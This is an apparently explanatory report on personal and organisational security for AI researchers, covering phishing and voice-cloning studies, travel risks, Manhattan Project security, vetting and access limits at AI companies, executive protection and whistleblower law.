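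NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) recommends Lockdown Mode on iPhones, which is designed to stop spyware that can infect a phone without the owner doing anything. The mode blocks most message attachments and some web features, so some websites stop working properly. It won't help if Lena installs a malicious app at an interviewer's request. Automatic updates are less trouble and protect against many more attackers.

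The same guidance advises people to keep work on devices that their employer manages, because attackers may find personal ones easier to compromise. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* points out that attackers take the easiest path, whether through a work device or a personal one. People usually mix the two because it is convenient. For example, Lena emails a draft to her personal account to read on the train, and the company's secret is then stored there.

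### Unexpected offers and phishing

Employers commonly respond to phishing with training, but good evidence shows that the usual kind achieves very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned staff either to receive training whenever they clicked on a fake phishing message or to see only an error page, then sent them ten different messages over eight months.

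Trained staff clicked on phishing messages 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained staff. The choice of message made much more difference. In every group, fewer than 3 per cent clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 30 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. More than half of all staff clicked at least once during the study. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, which probably explains much of the poor result. People who completed interactive training did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

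A reduction of 1.7 points helps an employer even less if an attacker needs only one victim. In a team of 20 people who each have a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88 per cent. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3 per cent lowers the team's chance to 82 per cent.

AI has made personalized phishing cheap. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested phishing messages on about 7,700 university email addresses. Software searched the web for each address and wrote a message tailored to its owner, at a cost of about $0.03. Ten per cent of recipients clicked, so each click cost the senders about $0.30. About 4 per cent clicked on generic messages. The university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 messages.

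Messages that people wrote by hand did better still, at 24 per cent, though only 100 recipients got one. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap among its 101 participants. Messages by AI and messages by human experts each got 54 per cent of their recipients to click. The groups were small, but Czybik and colleagues used fairly weak models that anyone can run at home, so an attacker with a better one would probably get more than 10 per cent.

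In the university experiment, people with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others. The software seems to have handled long profiles badly and written vaguer messages. Deleting her podcasts would therefore give Lena little protection from phishing.

Some standard advice is also out of date. CREST still lists poor spelling and generic greetings as warning signs, but AI-written messages have neither. Lena is safer with a rule that doesn't depend on her noticing anything. When a professor she has never met proposes a joint paper, she finds his number on his university's website and calls him. She checks recruiters the same way.

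This check exposes impostors, but it can't show what a real person intends. The professor may be real but working for someone else, and CREST warns that some attackers create whole organisations with websites and invented staff. Lena still has to ask who is paying and notice which questions her contact asks.

### Voices on the telephone

A familiar voice on the phone is no longer good proof of who is calling. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge whether recordings were real or fake in an online game. Players recognised 71 per cent of the fake voices but only 64 per cent of the real ones. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players recognised 61 per cent of them. Practice raised overall accuracy by about four points and then stopped helping.

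If half of the alarming calls Lena's parents receive were fake, and her parents judged them as well as these players did, about 31 per cent of the calls that sounded real to them would be fake.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Those voices were strangers', but a second study tested familiar ones. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers called people with the cloned voice of a relative or friend, apparently from that person's own number. The study had only 14 participants, but they found the calls highly persuasive, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a code word.

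Scam calls may be harder to judge than neutral recordings. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam-call clips to 22 people, who were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Many relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had also written into the AI voices' scripts. The exact figure is unreliable because the study used so few clips and listeners.

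Lena and her parents can agree on two steps. They hang up and call back on a saved number, which defeats a caller who has only faked the number on the screen. If nobody answers, they ask for a code word the family chose in person and never wrote in a chat. Frightened people forget code words, so the family should practise once or twice. A code word doesn't help if someone really has kidnapped Lena's brother, so her parents also need to know whom to call in that case.

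### Saying less and holding less

Lena can reduce what a friendly stranger learns by deciding in advance which subjects she won't discuss outside the office: the unpublished technique, what her team has tried without success, and who works on what. A prepared reply, such as "I can only talk about what we've published", saves her from judging each question at a party. She can also remove her project's name from her professional profile. She breaks the rule when a conversation is interesting, because answering good questions is a large part of what she enjoys about research.

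Having less access and fewer files protects Lena from thieves, and it makes her less useful to a coercer who knows about it. She can delete old files from her personal accounts and ask her manager to remove access she no longer needs. An administrator of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave similar advice in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. A breach could expose private messages, drafts and even deleted comments, and the site generally won't erase them on request. The administrator thought an intruder would be more likely to search this material for passwords than to publish it, but was writing for people without valuable corporate secrets, who have less to lose than Lena.

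She can't delete other people's copies, and she can't forget the technique. She may also have a legal duty to keep some records.

### Her home address

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, often publish home addresses. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) says an easily found address makes a person more vulnerable. Researchers can search for their own names, ask each broker to remove their details, and repeat this a few times a year because the details tend to reappear. Since August 2026, brokers in California have had to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website.

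Keeping personal details offline can protect a researcher from an angry stranger, who may give up if a search finds nothing. It is less effective against someone patient, because property registers are often public, data from old breaches still circulates, and a relative may post a photograph of the front door with its location attached. CREST advises researchers to talk to their families about such photographs and to accept that not everyone will change their habits at once.

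### Travel

Lena's summer visit is probably her largest risk of serious harm, and changing her phone's settings won't remove it. She can travel with a phone and laptop that hold only what she needs for the trip and aren't signed in to her work accounts. Officials who search these devices will find little, but they may wonder why the devices are so empty, and they can still question her about what she remembers.

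When a researcher visits the country she emigrated from, officials may treat her as their own citizen, and her adopted country's embassy may be unable to see her. Before leaving, she can ask her employer and a lawyer whether people in her position have had trouble there. She can also agree to message a friend at fixed times. If she misses two messages, the friend calls her employer, her lawyer and a named official, in that order. This plan can't prevent an exit ban, but without it, days could pass before anyone knows she needs help.

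Lena would be safer meeting her parents in a third country, but that works only if they are well enough to travel and their government lets them leave. She may reasonably decide to go home anyway, because her father is 79 and the chance of trouble seems small.

### Recording and reporting

When Lena gets a threat or a suspicious approach, she should keep the message, note the date and the account it came from, and tell her employer's security team. NPSA's *How could you be targeted online* advises people not to reply and to take screenshots. If she has followed the NCSC's advice to use disappearing messages, the app may delete the evidence before she saves it.

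Early reports help other people. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training didn't help and may have made employees more likely to click, but their reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, and they kept reporting throughout. A stranger who has written to Lena may also have written to the other eleven people who know the technique.

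The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants people to report a mistaken click even if it happened on a personal device. It also offers to tell people at high risk if it learns of an incident affecting their personal accounts, according to *What to do if you think you are the victim of transnational repression*, the British government's guidance for people whom foreign states threaten abroad.

Reporting does not always protect researchers, and some with relatives abroad fear it will make them suspects. But if Lena doesn't report an approach and it comes out later, it will look much worse than if she had disclosed it the same week. She could ask a lawyer how to word her report.

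### Where personal precautions stop working

These precautions work well against criminals and opportunists, who can usually find an easier victim. An intelligence service that wants Lena's technique in particular will keep trying. It can buy a software flaw that nobody has repaired, send someone to befriend her over a year, or approach one of her eleven colleagues instead. NCSC New Zealand's *NCSC guidance for high profile individuals* (2024) says that even basic protections can stop some of the most sophisticated attacks. They also push the service towards methods that cost more and are more likely to get it caught.

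A researcher's own precautions are almost useless against a military attack. Israel found one Iranian scientist even at a relative's house. Leaving the weapons programme might have protected him, if his government had allowed it.

Precautions can also cause problems. In one of Google's experiments, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when they needed it to log in. If one in 100 unexpected offers is hostile, a researcher who refuses them all turns away 99 honest people, some of whom would have been good collaborators. Lena therefore checks offers instead of ignoring them.

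Worrying about cloned voices can also do harm. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of real voices that listeners recognised as real fell from 73 to 64 per cent, while their success at spotting fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of every recording. Parents who have heard many warnings might hang up on a daughter who has been stopped at an airport and is allowed only one call.

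## What employers and governments provide

Lena can protect her own accounts, but only an employer or a government can post a guard in the lobby, check a new colleague's background or decide who else may read the training code. The United States did nearly all of these things at once during the Second World War.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave its leading scientists bodyguards. Army counterintelligence agents accompanied Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and two others almost continuously, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. The colonel who proposed the guards wanted them to double as drivers, to hide their real job and reduce the risk of accidents. One guard, a former Chicago policeman, posed as a physicist's special assistant.

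The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, worried about accidents too. In *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance* (1943), he asked Oppenheimer not to fly, because "the time saved is not worth the risk". Groves also asked him not to drive more than a few miles, to avoid lonely roads unless he had protection, and to take a guard when driving in town, especially after dark.

Prominent scientists travelled under false names. Oppenheimer used the name James Oberhelm, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Niels Bohr and his son Aage became Nicholas and James Baker, though other scientists knew who "Uncle Nick" was (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Father's Day Tribute*). The agents who followed the Bohrs found them hard to protect. Lansdale (1944), in *Bohr's Safety*, reported one agent's complaint that the two men ignored traffic lights. They once crossed a busy junction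 diagonally against a red light, and another agent had to block half the traffic with his car.

Investigators found no German or Japanese spying on the Manhattan Project during the war, and no enemy agent is known to have attacked its scientists, so it is unclear whether the bodyguards prevented any attacks. Guards could also be used to watch the scientists they protected. In June 1943 an intelligence officer who suspected Oppenheimer of communist ties suggested giving him two bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from Axis agents but also to keep a check on him. Groves read the officer's report and cleared Oppenheimer anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

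The army also relied heavily on compartmentation. Most employees worked in small teams that could not discuss their work with other teams. Managers divided factory blueprints so that no one could work out what the whole plant was for. Oppenheimer won an exception for the scientists at Los Alamos, who could talk fairly freely among themselves and held a weekly seminar. But censors read the scientists' mail, and the scientists needed permission to visit other laboratories. They also forgot to lock up documents, and night patrols collected about thirty a week.

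Many scientists thought the secrecy slowed them down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that without compartmentation the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard had reasons to resent the army, but Groves's own scientific adviser also worried that the rules were too strict.

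*CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016) reports that Lansdale, who ran the project's security, was responsible for 400,000 background investigations. Even so, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both spied for the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, without knowing about each other. Counterintelligence agents learned of the spying there only after the war. Fuchs had arrived with a British team, and the Americans had trusted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. Compartmentation could not stop him from passing on bomb designs, because his job required him to know them.

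### Limiting access at AI companies

AI companies have adopted milder versions of these rules. By July 2025 OpenAI was using "tenting", in which only approved members of a project may see its code and data or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, adds that the company had introduced fingerprint scans, vetted staff more closely and taken some systems off the internet. The changes sped up after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

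Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later let more people see what they needed. Tenting also offers little protection against a recorder hidden in a conference room, such as the one OpenAI found in September 2026.

One argument for limiting access to AI model weights is that small risks add up across employees. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the think tank RAND, doubts that any head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they could trust with 98 per cent confidence not to steal the weights. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said that even 50 such people would be too many. The chance that none of them would steal the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

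| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

The last column applies if the company requires two people to approve any copying. The real risk could be lower, because two willing thieves would have to find each other. It could also be higher, because a thief might trick an honest colleague into approving the copy. Either way, cutting the number of people from 50 to 10 and adding a second approval helps far more than making each of the 50 slightly more trustworthy.

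In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for protecting AI model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should have a reasonable chance of stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. Their group wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

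Much of the draft concerns chips and buildings, but it also sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one that American officials complete for a security clearance. The demands then increase with access:

| Sensitivity level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring and periodic criminal record checks |
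| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, and advance notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for handling model weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only people at level 5 could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. These rules would have made it harder for Linwei Ding to hide that he was in China by having a colleague scan his badge.

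The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for level 5. Thiergart and colleagues suspect companies may need the government's help, because an employer can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent.

### Vetting step by step

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past jobs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that it can't identify debts that make someone easy to bribe, contacts with foreign intelligence or other grounds for blackmail. It may not even establish who the applicant is, since North Koreans have used stolen identities to get American IT jobs. Anthropic warned investors about such applicants when it filed to go public, and said outsiders might also pressure its employees to share data (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

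Just Security recommends that AI companies adapt the *technology control plan*, a set of written rules that defence contractors and chip makers use to decide who may see controlled technology. A company would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It identifies its sensitive technology and the jobs that give access to it.
2. It grades each job by how much harm the person doing it could cause.
3. It confirms every employee's immigration status and checks their name against government lists. Most people need nothing more.
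4. It looks more closely at people who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. For example, it asks about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those governments' agents.
5. It investigates the few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards most thoroughly, including their finances and foreign ties, and keeps checking them after they start work.
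6. It records what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file.

AI companies face a new security problem. A chip maker can protect a design by monitoring who opens the file, but an employee with access to a powerful unreleased model might get the equivalent of a secret file by asking the model for it.

Later checks matter at least as much as the first one. A check at hiring could not have revealed Ding's job offer from a Chinese startup, because the offer came three years later. A later check might have found the company he was publicly promoting to investors.

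A thorough check also produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 2,000 employees is a thief, and that the check flags 60 per cent of thieves and 5 per cent of honest people. A company that checked all 10,000 of its employees would flag three of its five thieves and about 500 innocent people. If it thoroughly checked only the 200 people with the most dangerous access, it would flag about 10 innocent people. Reducing false alarms is a good reason to match the scrutiny to the job, apart from the cost.

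Vetting failed to catch the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, and even the best vetting will miss some people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that foreign agents are especially hard to catch, even for organisations with world-class personnel security.

California law complicates vetting at the many AI companies based there. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant in writing what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies can't safely show a suspected agent the evidence. Just Security suggests that Congress exempt a small set of sensitive AI jobs from the rules.

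The federal government could also keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from early June to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but no agency has to provide it.

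A secret recommendation would be worse for an honest applicant than a report she can read. If an investigator has confused her with someone of the same name, a copy of the report lets her correct the mistake. Several prosecutions under the China Initiative failed once a judge or the prosecutors examined the evidence properly, but an applicant rejected on a secret recommendation would get no such review. Having an independent official read the file and hear her answer would remove much of this objection.

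### Guards and executive protection

Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and regularly tells employees about new threats, a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal. Its guards have instructions to calm people rather than detain them, which helps explain why the man who walked into the lobby in April 2026 could leave. AI companies also increasingly discourage staff from wearing company logos outside the office, which costs nothing and makes it harder for a stranger to pick out an employee on the street.

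Companies provide personal bodyguards mostly to executives. In 2025, 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. Oracle's spending rose from $3 million to $5.6 million in a year, mainly to protect its founder's home. Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding its chief executive in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*).

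Anger about AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. Companies in many industries spent more on security after a gunman killed the head of a large American health insurer in December 2024. The figures also include only disclosed spending, and companies have to disclose such benefits mainly for their top executives, so a company could protect fifty researchers without reporting it.

Still, the available evidence suggests that employers allocate protection by fame and rank. An Anthropic security employee wrote online that his job had grown from protecting the chief executive in 2025 to covering the founders, other senior executives and their families around the world. This approach makes sense when the threat is an angry stranger, who chooses people he has heard of. It is less useful to someone like Ana, the mathematician whose proof an intelligence service wants, because she has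 a guard at the office but none at home.

Office security also depends on guards who earn far less than the people they protect. Later in 2026, the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites authorised a strike over pay, and a union leader asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. According to the reporter Boguslaw, Anthropic responded by advising its employees to work from home.

### What governments offer

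Warnings are the cheapest help a government can give. Intelligence agencies see approaches to many companies and can tell each one what to look for, as the National Counterintelligence and Security Center does in its bulletins for universities. But the more specific warnings are often classified, and Gekker and colleagues note that a company can receive them only if some of its staff have clearances. The June 2026 memorandum also allows agencies to share intelligence with AI companies, test their defences and help secure data centres.

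A US presidential memorandum of January 2021 told agencies to require a security programme at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. The programme should cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and training on insider threats. Grant applicants also have to disclose foreign jobs and funding. These rules mainly protect the research, though a briefing before a trip may also protect the researcher. A mathematician at a small college below the funding threshold may have no security programme or travel briefing.

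Frazier proposes three ways for the American government to protect AI experts. The most ambitious is a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, in which the US Marshals guard witnesses, move them to another city and usually give them new names. Frazier does not expect AI experts to change their names, but a researcher who works remotely from a small town might agree to move to a city with more police. He acknowledges that bringing experts together could make them easier to find.

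His second proposal is to subsidise companies that protect their staff better. This raises fewer concerns about civil liberties, and researchers might start to choose employers partly for the security they offer. His third proposal is a channel for companies to tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about threatening emails, suspicious events and senior staff's trips abroad.

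Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 a year per person in today's money, and expects it to cost more for people who refuse to become anonymous. Protecting them would probably cost several times as much, because a witness is fairly safe once nobody knows where she is, but a researcher who publishes and speaks at conferences needs guards. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for critics of AI companies, prices a bodyguard in the low thousands of dollars a day. At $2,000 a day, a bodyguard costs $730,000 a year. Anthropic spends more than 30 times Frazier's figure on protecting its chief executive.

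At $730,000 per researcher, full-time bodyguards for 1,000 researchers would cost $730 million a year. This would be hard to justify, since no state is known to have killed anyone for their work on AI. Information sharing costs far less and would also help against theft and coercion, which are more likely than killings. Guards make more sense for a few weeks after a specific threat.

When the danger is much greater, a government can go as far as Iran did and move scientists into safe houses. Swan and Nuki (2025) write in *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* that Israel allegedly keeps a list of about 100 scientists who survived the war of June 2025. It is not clear whether the scientists who died in air strikes the following March were living in safe houses, so their deaths don't prove that hiding was useless. But a safe house works only while its address stays secret, and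 Israel had offered rewards to informants. Los Alamos was safer mainly because no enemy bomber could reach New Mexico.

### Who is left out

Most of these measures protect only current employees of the companies that provide them. Marta, the university mathematician who can break RSA, has no security team, and neither do most researchers at small startups. If Lena resigns, she loses the protection of her company's security staff on her last day, even though she will remember the company's unpublished technique for as long as it is worth stealing. The draft standard for level 5 restricts what employees in the most sensitive roles may do after they leave, but its summary of their duties includes no commitment to protect them.

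A company could let former staff report suspicious approaches to its security team for a year or two after they leave, which would fill part of this gap cheaply and clearly serve the company's own interest. Universities and small companies could share a security adviser, and anyone can report a threat to the police. Bodyguards are harder to share, so a poorly funded researcher who receives a serious threat may have to rely on friends and move temporarily.

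Vetting may also drive away foreign researchers. Just Security cites a study in which 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. China is also recruiting such people. Companies can lose fewer of them by judging what people do instead of where they were born, and by applying the strictest checks to very few jobs. But a test based on foreign contacts most affects people with parents abroad, and companies would still have to follow the export rules on military technology. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese nationals away from tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, while letting them use models for other work.

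Background checks are intrusive. A company that asks about debts, illnesses and relatives creates the kind of file that hackers stole from the US government in 2015. The company can record only the decision and delete the answers, but this makes it harder to review the decision later or notice changes in the person's circumstances.

### The dispute over monitoring activists

Security teams also watch people outside the company. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", which helps it notice when someone is becoming more dangerous. It was already tracking several of the people it reported to the police.

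Boguslaw argues in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic is building a system to monitor people who oppose AI. He cites a podcast in which the company's security managers described an executive's visit to a large city. A contractor warned them an hour ahead that a protest would start earlier than planned, and they sent the executive by another route to a service entrance. He also found a job advertisement for an analyst to investigate global threats including terrorism, crime and activism. Anthropic did not respond to his questions.

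The protest is weak evidence of sinister surveillance, because its time and place were presumably public and a guard who reads about a demonstration and avoids it does the demonstrators no harm. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism among threats, as if campaigning against a company were dangerous. It doesn't show that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful campaigners, but the company has not published rules against doing so.

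Boguslaw calls the reports to police "pre-crime" policing and complains that in one case Anthropic refused to show officers the user's messages. The refusal may have protected the user's privacy, but it also left the police unable to judge whether the threat was serious. A reasonable rule would be to open a file only when someone threatens violence, follows an employee or tries to get into a building, and to delete it after a fixed period. An outside auditor could check compliance. The rule would still have allowed Anthropic to track the customer who threatened to bring a gun to the office.

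### What whistleblower law protects

When a researcher believes her company is hiding a danger, her safety, salary and perhaps visa depend on the people she wants to report.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company must pay her legal fees if she wins.

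These protections exclude contractors and apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Lena works on making training cheaper, so she probably doesn't qualify, even if she is the first to notice a problem. She would have to rely on older laws. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, and a 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and neither SB 53 nor the 2016 law protects someone who gives a secret document to a journalist.

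Using these rights can be difficult. The anonymous *How to Stay Healthy and Well* claims that several large law firms refused to take the case because an executive of the AI company had already consulted them, which created a conflict of interest. Nobody has confirmed this account, but finding a lawyer before a dispute begins is sensible.

None of these laws provides a bodyguard, stops harassment by strangers or prevents a foreign government from pressuring a whistleblower's parents. Good information security can make reporting harder, because software that detects an engineer copying files for a Chinese startup will also detect her copying them for the attorney general. A company that wants both security and honest reports could let an independent lawyer or auditor receive such files, and forbid its security team to investigate who sent them.
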